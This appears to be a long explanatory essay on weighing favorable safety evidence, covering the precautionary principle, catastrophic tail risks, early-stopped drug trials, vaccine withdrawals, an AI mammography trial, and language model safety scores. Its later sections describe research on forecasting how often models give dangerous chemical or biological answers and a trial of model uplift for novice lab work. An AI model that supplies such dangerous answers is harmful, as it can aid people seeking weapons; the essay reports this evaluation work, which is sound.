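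Sunstein objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing also carries risks. Applied evenly, it would forbid both deploying robotaxis and keeping them off the road, since people would then go on driving, and human driving could never pass the strictest test. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones that kill more people.

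This is a good argument against banning anything its supporters can't prove harmless, but a weaker one against placing the burden of proof on the company. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who favors placing it there, despite some dangers, because the company is best able to produce the evidence. Deciding who must produce the evidence is separate from deciding how much proof to require, so a state could refuse any company that won't disclose its mileage and still, if the stakes are low, approve one that discloses everything and is 60% likely to be safer.

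The case is harder when nobody can put a probability on the disaster. Some philosophers then recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's 2024 article describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would sensibly choose B.

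Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends the maximin rule only when there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what the safer option gives up, and the other options could lead to outcomes the chooser can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but finds it attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable.

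Stopping Waymo's fleet fails Gardiner's second condition because it would lead to about 40 more serious crashes a year. Sending each software update to a few cars first probably meets the condition, since the only downside is a short delay for the other cars. Maximin is therefore more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to deploy.

### Catastrophes without a known limit

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argues mathematically, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, that experience can't teach us enough about extreme events to show that they are safe to ignore. From 22 studies, he roughly estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

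In Weitzman's model, the probability of ever larger losses falls more slowly than the losses grow, so the expected loss is infinite, a result known as the Dismal Theorem. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to put a very large but limited value on civilization, and the policy advice depended heavily on that value.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs special conditions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that they don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. A simplified version in Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes them easy to see. Let *c* be the consumption that people have left after a disaster. Near zero, suppose the probability density of *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and the loss in welfare grows like *c*^(1 − *α*), where *α* is greater than 1 and measures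 aversion to risk. The expected loss from the worst disasters is the integral of *c*^(*k* + 1 − *α*) down to zero, which is finite only if

*k* > *α* − 2

A smaller *k* means a fatter tail. With *k* = 1.5 and *α* = 2.5 the expected loss is finite, while with *k* = 1 and *α* = 3.5 it is infinite. An infinite expected loss therefore requires both a fat tail and a loss that grows without limit, and fast enough. Nordhaus thinks no real society values losses this way. If one did, it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

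Weitzman's best answer to Nordhaus, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), relies on climate evidence rather than the theorem. Carbon dioxide stayed roughly between 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years and had since reached 385. Further warming could release methane from permafrost and the seabed, which would cause more warming. Even if the loss has a limit, that limit may be as high as the value of civilization. Nordhaus is right that an equation can't make every conceivable disaster decisive, but catastrophic warming has a physical cause that scientists can study, as Weitzman argues.

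Without such a cause, people can justify any decision by claiming a large enough loss. If someone claims that a new AI system has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, enough to block a system that would save 100 lives a year for decades. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths, too small to affect the decision. When someone has made up the probability, no evidence could distinguish between these two figures. A supporter could just as easily make up a one in a million chance that the system will save humanity from extinction.

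### When a tail risk deserves weight

Three questions help separate a serious tail risk from an invented one. All three are about the risk that deployment adds, since a danger that would be the same without deployment can't affect the decision.

Anyone who warns that a deployment could lead to disaster should be able to describe how, in enough detail for an engineer to check each step. An attack through a robotaxi fleet's software updates meets this test, and the company can investigate such an attack and make it harder to carry out. A warning that AI on the roads might somehow end badly gives the company nothing specific to investigate or prevent.

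**Have there been precursors?** Precursors are smaller events with a similar cause. One software update led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, and a power cut stalled many of its cars at once. Both events show that a single cause can affect much of the fleet, though neither shows that an outsider could take control of it. A lack of precursors is reassuring only if there have been many chances for one to occur.

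Even a small chance of the worst case matters if the loss would be hundreds of times what the system saves in a year, or if nobody can put a limit on it. If the loss would be about the same as a year's savings, reviewers can include it in the average and proceed.

A risk with a plausible mechanism and no limit on the possible harm deserves weight even without precursors, because the first event could be the disaster. If a risk has neither a mechanism nor precursors, it should not hold up a deployment, however large the imagined loss, though it may be worth paying someone to look for a mechanism.

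These questions can miss a fault nobody has thought of, like the one behind the school bus incidents. This is another reason to release updates in small batches.

The questions also help when no one can defend a number. Sunstein asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within 50 years and sees no basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. An official deciding about a particular AI system can ask, without choosing a probability, how that system could cause such harm, whether similar systems have already failed in smaller ways, and what would stop a failure from spreading.

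A risk that passes the test still has to be weighed against the benefit. Nuclear power has a known mechanism for disaster and has had serious accidents. The philosopher Jon Elster used it as an example of when to plan for the worst, but Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date. Countries that replaced reactors with coal accepted more deaths from air pollution to avoid a disaster that might never have happened.

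## What medical trials do with a favorable result

Slotkin's op-ed argued that cities should treat Waymo's record the way doctors treat a trial that ends early because the drug plainly works. According to CleanTechnica, it criticized Washington, D.C., for postponing a report needed for wider use of the cars and Boston for considering a human safety operator in every car. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) describes a similar appeal in a letter from doctors, which asks states and cities to encourage deployment where the data support it and calls for standard crash reporting from all companies.

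Medical researchers have detailed rules for acting on early success. Waymo's data easily meet the statistical part of those rules but lack several of the other safeguards.

### How a trial stops early

Researchers assign patients at random to the treatment or a comparison group, so the two groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. While the trial runs, a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results a few times and recommends whether to continue. The researchers and the company usually can't see these interim results.

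The board needs limits fixed in advance because repeated looks produce false alarms. If a treatment does nothing and the board tests it once at the usual 5% level, there is a 5% chance that it will seem to make a difference. With five looks at the growing data, the chance that at least one will seem to show an effect is about 14%. The O'Brien-Fleming method, which two statisticians published in 1979, keeps the total at 5% by demanding very strong evidence at first. It uses the z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. For look *k* of five, the trial can stop if

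*z* ≥ 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

These limits control false alarms, but trials that stop early still tend to overestimate the benefit. Suppose a treatment works and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting its effect. At the second look, the expected z-score is about 2.1, but the trial can stop only if the score is 3.23 or more. About one such trial in eight would stop at that look, and each would show an effect at least one and a half times the true one.

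Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same questions. On average, the relative risk (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed trials. If completed trials showed a 20% reduction in deaths, the stopped ones would typically show a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events. Critics replied that the comparison overstates the bias, because removing the trials with the most striking early results leaves a set of completed trials that understates the benefit.

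### How Waymo's data compare

Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of so few crashes would correspond to a z-score of about 9.4, twice what the strictest O'Brien-Fleming limit requires. Even if the true human benchmark were half as high, the z-score would be about 6.

There is also no sign that Slotkin picked a lucky moment. The reduction in serious crashes was 91% after nearly 100 million miles, 94% after 220 million and 95% after 271 million. These totals overlap, but if the first figure had been a fluke, the reduction would probably have shrunk as the miles accumulated.

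The most important thing missing from Waymo's evidence is random assignment. Doctors sometimes accept a treatment without it when the effect is very large. Glasziou and colleagues (2007) suggested that a tenfold difference in rates is very unlikely to come from bias alone. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 19 times as many serious crashes as its cars, but only 5.6 times as many injury crashes. The evidence is therefore close to what doctors would accept without a randomized trial, provided the counts and the benchmark are sound.

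A randomized trial would also be feasible. Uber dispatches Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, so it could randomly assign riders who accept either to a robotaxi or a human driver. If Uber's drivers crash as often as the average driver, 5 million miles in each group should produce about 19 injury crashes with the human drivers and 3 with the robotaxis. One large service would cover those miles in a few months, and the results would replace the poor data on how Waymo compares with Uber.

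Waymo also has no monitoring board, so it decides for itself when to publish. And it keeps changing its software, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

Slotkin's comparison also leaves out regulatory review. When a board stops a trial for benefit, patients in the comparison group can get the treatment, but a regulator still has to review the evidence before doctors can prescribe it widely. The approval covers one company's drug for the kind of patients it was tested on. Slotkin is therefore right to criticize rules that keep Waymo out of cities much like those it already serves, but the comparison doesn't extend to Waymo's competitors or to very different roads.

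### Harms that trials are too small to find

Stopping a trial early also makes researchers less likely to notice a rare side effect, because fewer patients take the drug before approval. Even completed trials are small for this purpose. For drugs that people take for years for conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines from 1994 recommend about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 who take the drug for six months and 100 who take it for a year.

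| People who took the drug without a case | Highest rate still plausible, by the rule of three |
|---|---|
| 100 for a year | 1 in 33 |
| 300 to 600 for six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 1,500 in total | 1 in 500 |

If a drug kills 1 patient in 5,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 1,500 patients in a trial will die of it. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 will die of it. Regulators know this and still approve such drugs, because requiring a trial of 15,000 people for every drug would keep many good ones from patients for years. They rely on surveillance after approval, in which doctors and companies report suspected side effects and officials compare the number of reports with the number expected by chance.

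Surveillance works much better when officials know how many people took the drug. For vaccines, they know the approximate number of doses. The comparable figure for driverless cars is mileage, but federal rules don't require companies to report it, which is why Slotkin asked for it in an op-ed.

### RotaShield

In August 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children. Trials had found intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 who got a placebo. If the vaccine had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. The label mentioned the cases, but nobody could tell whether the vaccine had caused them.

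By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases after vaccination, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, researchers would expect only one extra case among the infants vaccinated in the trials.

In the US, vaccinating about 4 million babies a year would have caused roughly 400 cases of intussusception. Most cases are treatable. If 1% were fatal, 4 babies a year would have died. Rotavirus killed an estimated 20 to 60 American children a year and put more than 50,000 in the hospital. Judged by deaths alone, the vaccine may have been worth keeping even in the US. But officials didn't yet know how large the risk was, and they were recommending the vaccine for healthy babies whose parents had to trust the whole vaccination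 program.

In poor countries the case for the vaccine was much stronger. Parashar and colleagues (2003) estimated that rotavirus killed 440,000 children a year worldwide, nearly all of them in poor countries, and about 1 child in 293 by age five. At that rate, 34 of every 10,000 children would die. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 17 children and cause about one case of intussusception, so it would save far more children than it killed even if every case were fatal.

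FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says that people who die because a regulator rejects a good drug lie in "an invisible graveyard." The US rejection of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, plausibly led to such deaths, although the US never forbade other countries to use it. At a World Health Organization meeting in 2000, officials from poor countries said they could hardly give their children a vaccine that Americans had rejected. The organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for every country until 2009, after two new ones had become available.

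The number of lives lost depends on how many children RotaShield would have reached, which nobody knows. It was expensive, and researchers had done little testing of it in Africa and Asia. If it had reached one child in ten and prevented half the deaths among them, it would have saved about 22,000 lives a year.

The manufacturers of the two new vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to look for intussusception. One trial found 6 cases in the vaccine group and 7 in the placebo group within a month of a dose. Surveillance has since found that the new vaccines also cause intussusception, in somewhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 US infants. Health officials kept recommending them, because by then they knew both the risk and the much larger benefit.

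### The ten-day pause

Johnson & Johnson gave its COVID-19 vaccine to nearly 22,000 people in its main trial. One man had a blood clot in the brain, and the company briefly halted the trial, but it couldn't tell from one case whether the vaccine was responsible. The FDA authorized the vaccine in February 2021. On April 13, after about 6.8 million doses, the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing its use because six women had developed clots in the brain along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The combination is very unusual, and European regulators had just linked it to a similar vaccine from AstraZeneca.

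By the time the pause ended on April 23, officials had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, in about 8 million doses. They judged that the benefits outweighed the risk and added a warning. The final US rate was about 3.2 cases per million doses. At that rate, a trial would have needed to vaccinate over 900,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

The pause probably left few Americans without protection, because the vaccine made up less than 5% of US doses and the other two vaccines were plentiful. It also gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse. But YouGov found that the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%.

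South Africa also paused use of the vaccine for about two weeks, although it had no other vaccine to offer its health workers. The same precaution therefore had a greater downside there, as it had with RotaShield. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about 7 clotting cases and prevent roughly 300 hospital admissions for COVID-19. That makes the vaccine a good option if the alternative is no vaccine, but a poor one if another vaccine prevents as many admissions without the clots. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another.

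Approving RotaShield exposed babies to a harm that the trials had missed, and withdrawing it may have led to many more deaths elsewhere. The Johnson & Johnson pause shows how officials can limit both errors. They approved the vaccine on good evidence of benefit, noticed a very rare harm within weeks, and paused its use only long enough to find out how common the harm was and how to respond.

### How much error a drug regulator should accept

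Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate a separate figure for each disease by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, much as in the threshold formula. Leaving out the cost of the trial itself, the average harm per patient is

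*p*₀ × *α* × *c*₁ + *p*₁ × *β* × *c*₂

Here *p*₀ is the chance, before the trial, that the drug is useless, and *p*₁ is the chance that it works. The method sets both to one half. *α* is the chance of approving a useless drug, and *β* is the chance of rejecting one that works. *c*₁ is the harm from a useless drug's side effects, and *c*₂ is the harm from going without a drug that works.

The method takes both harms from official US figures on the burden of disease, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, the working paper behind the article, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. For *c*₂, they added a disease's yearly deaths to the years people lived with disability from it, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The model also counts harm during the trial. Trial patients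 may take a useless drug with side effects, and each additional patient delays a good drug for everyone else.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
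| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Deadlier diseases justify weaker proof because a useless drug harms these patients less than missing one that works. With the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug, the pancreatic cancer trial would reject a good drug 19% of the time. Raising the limit to 27.9% cuts that to 1.2% and reduces the average harm from wrong decisions by about four-fifths. The 2019 article gives limits of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

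The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs entering such trials work. Most drugs for pancreatic cancer have failed in large trials. If only one in ten works, the same model gives a limit of about 4% instead of 28%. The 4% limit is still looser than the standard 2.5%, but much closer to it.

A looser limit could also attract worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) reports that companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for every one they submit to a final-stage trial. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. With a 2.5% limit, testing a useless drug brings in $25 million on average, so the company loses money. With a 27.9% limit, it brings in $279 million, so companies would have a reason to test drugs they don't believe in. The paper therefore suggests setting the limit at about a quarter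 of the ratio of the trial's cost to the reward, or 1.25% in this example. An easy standard for robotaxis could likewise attract companies whose cars are worse than Waymo's.

The model also weakens the common appeal to the national death toll. If twice as many people have a disease, wrongly approving a drug does twice as much harm, but so does wrongly rejecting one. The best limit therefore depends mainly on how severe the disease is for each patient, and the number of patients hardly affects it once there are more than about 200,000. More patients do justify a larger trial. Similarly, 39,000 road deaths a year are a good reason to study robotaxis thoroughly and quickly, but they don't by themselves justify accepting weaker proof.

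### An AI result with the right evidence behind it

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening. Its headline result was favorable, with 29% more cancers found. The trial also collected much of the evidence needed to interpret that result.

In ordinary European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 of them.

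| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An early safety check on the first 80,033 women looked favorable, with 20% more cancers found, though the increase could have been due to chance. The researchers went on to analyze the full group, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) reported a 29% increase.

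Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused illness. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening, and are often aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report an interval-cancer ratio of 0.88 for AI-supported versus standard screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

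The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, a margin set in advance. It succeeded narrowly, since about two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit of the confidence interval past 20%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a report supplied by the journal, nevertheless states that AI "reduces" interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

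Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterward, so the AI group had 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment makes it unlikely that so many more women in that group had cancer to begin with. Some of the 65 were probably cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and screening is meant to catch those early. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman but that doctors treated anyway.

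As one reason for concern, ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* reports that the AI group had more early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of them low-grade, without a matching fall in such cancers between screenings. Overdiagnosis would also inflate the trial's sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, sensitivity with AI would fall to about 77%.

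Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also covered only one round of screening in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It did not record race or ethnicity, so researchers can't use it to check for the kind of bias other studies have found in medical AI.

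Even so, a similar Swedish clinic that is short of radiologists has good reason to adopt the system. The trial found no increase in missed cancers, false positives hardly changed, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings while at least one still looked at every mammogram. The evidence is much weaker for a clinic that wants to remove the radiologist, because MASAI did not test that.

The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on December 4 that EDITH, a larger British trial of AI-supported screening, had begun recruiting. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, the trial will include 660,000 women and assign whole clinic days at random. It will also compare the costs of replacing the second reader with AI and of using AI to sort mammograms. At MASAI's rate for ordinary reading, 660,000 women would have about 1,160 interval cancers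 within two years, compared with 175 in MASAI. If half the women get AI-supported reading, that many cancers would be just about enough to tell a 12% reduction from none.

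## Judging a language model by one safety score

A screening trial counts the women screened, and later diagnoses show which readings were wrong. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no equally obvious unit to count. People use the same model to fix a spreadsheet, ask about chest pain or talk through a divorce, and in most cases nobody learns what happened afterward. Companies therefore usually test a model on a fixed set of conversations and report the share of replies that break their rules or the share that follow them.

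### What a score measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, the default ChatGPT model at the time. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies as compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. On a similar set about psychosis and other severe symptoms, compliance rose from 27% to 92%.

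OpenAI deliberately tested conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 91% therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad reply. As with crash rates on different roads, the overall figure is a weighted average, but here the company chooses the weights. Suppose a model gives bad replies in 10% of hard conversations and 0.1% of easy ones. Its failure rate is 10% on a test of only hard conversations and about 5% on an even mix. If one real conversation in 100 is hard, the failure rate in ordinary use is about 0.2%.

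A test can also exaggerate progress if its questions were chosen because earlier models failed them. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are independent. On a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%.

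OpenAI gives three measures of improvement for severe mental health symptoms. Bad replies fell by 89% on the automated test (from 73% to 8%) and by an estimated 65% in real use. Clinicians found 39% fewer bad replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, but this comparison has a different starting point, so the three figures are consistent. The 65% figure is the most useful for judging deployment because it comes from real conversations, although OpenAI wrote the definitions and did the counting. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may depend on who grades the replies.

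The meaning of a safety score also depends on whether it counts replies or whole conversations. OpenAI estimates that its models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. If that means 95% of replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of including at least one bad reply. If it means 95% of conversations, the chance is 5%.

### From a small rate to a large count

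OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some overlap.

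The 9% failure rate comes from conversations chosen for their difficulty, so multiplying it by 1.2 million to get 108,000 dangerous replies a week would be a mistake. If the true rate were a tenth of that, about 11,000 people a week would still get a bad reply, which is reason enough to keep improving the model. But we can't tell whether a reply hurt or helped someone just from whether it followed the guidelines.

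The 1.2 million figure is even weaker evidence of harm, since people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 72,000 of them would die that way each year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, 720 more or fewer would die each year. Nobody knows the expected number for this group to within 1%, so researchers couldn't detect either effect from the total. They would have to compare similar people with and without access to the chatbot, or with different versions of it.

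The counts are uncertain because software has to find these conversations among many others. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 2,350 people, over 40% of them by mistake. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It has since replaced the model, so the 91% applies to a product that most users no longer have.

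### Forecasting answers too rare to appear in a test

By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000, and a popular model answers billions of questions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a small test. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In an ordinary test, a language model answers each question once and either passes or fails. But its output is partly random, so the same question might lead to 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous answer to each question, which they call the elicitation probability. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger set of questions.

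Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large *n*

−ln *p*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*k*)

The researchers estimate *A* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 questions and give a factor of 0.75. The other rows are predictions from the formula.

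| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Someone who asked the 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen no dangerous answer and might have called the model safe. Also, if a model is asked ten million questions, each with a one in a million chance of a dangerous answer, it will almost certainly give at least one.

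To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for larger ones. When they used 900 questions to predict the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

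Those forecasts mostly estimated the chance of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers checked whether the model's full answers contained a key piece of dangerous information, which is closer to what someone misusing the model wants. There, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

The method improves on counting failures, but Jones and colleagues did not test it at the scale of a popular chatbot, because that would mean generating millions or billions of questions. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the forecasts to extend to larger scales. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those people will ask. Someone trying to misuse a model will change tactics when a question fails, and Jones and colleagues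 did not study that. The method cannot forecast a kind of harm that nobody thought to look for.

### Health advice and the errors that matter

The best evidence that a language model can reduce medical errors comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. About half the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. The tool interrupted clinicians only when it found a serious problem, and they made every final decision.

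Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

The evidence that patients got healthier is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers also judged written records, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. Several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The benefit looked larger when language models, rather than doctors, graded the visits, which is a reason for caution about any safety score that one model gives another. GPT-4.1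 found 22% fewer treatment errors, while the doctors found 13% fewer.

A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, gave a much worse result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 medical cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, to check how urgently the model told patients to seek care. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. In one case, it described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. It also erred in the other direction, sending about 65% of the patients with non-urgent problems to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026).

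Overall accuracy would hide this pattern. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. One chatbot tells 10 of those 20 to wait and is right about everyone else. Another recognizes every emergency but sends 10 healthy people to the hospital. Both are 99% accurate, but the first chatbot's errors could kill several people, while the second's would waste some people's time. Anyone judging a triage tool should therefore ask for its results at each level of urgency, especially the number of missed emergencies.

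The 52% figure also has limits. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so misjudging a single emergency could add up to 16 failures. The cases were written descriptions, whereas real patients may leave out the important symptom or mention it only when asked. Most importantly, there is no human benchmark to compare the figure with. The advice could help people who would otherwise wait at home but harm those who would otherwise call a nurse.

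Other medical chatbots may make different errors. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool intended for doctors and found that its mistakes leaned toward caution. The Penda result doesn't contradict the ChatGPT Health result, because at Penda a clinician examined the patient and could reject bad advice, while a person alone at home may have nobody to catch a mistake. A regulator could reasonably approve the first use and hold back the second, even if the same model powered both.

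### When "no significant difference" is weak reassurance

A null result is another kind of favorable number. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether language models could help beginners acquire dangerous laboratory skills. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025.

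Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio of 0.79 looks reassuring, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial had too few successes to show whether the language model helped. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a real effect of that size would usually have produced the same result of "no significant difference".

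Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, though participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large average benefit for beginners, and it shows that high scores on written biology tests can overstate practical help.

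But the main worry is the few people who might cause a disaster with a model's help, not the average beginner. Suppose a model makes no difference to 99 people in 100 and enables the other one to succeed. In a group of 77, that adds less than one expected success, which no trial of this size could detect. Among 10,000 people who tried, it would add 100. The people most likely to cause a disaster may also be more skilled, more patient or better at using the models than the volunteers.

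Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial was more likely to reveal a danger because the models ran without the safety filters that companies can add to public products. But the models are now well over a year old, and a null result for one generation of models doesn't show that a more capable generation is safe.

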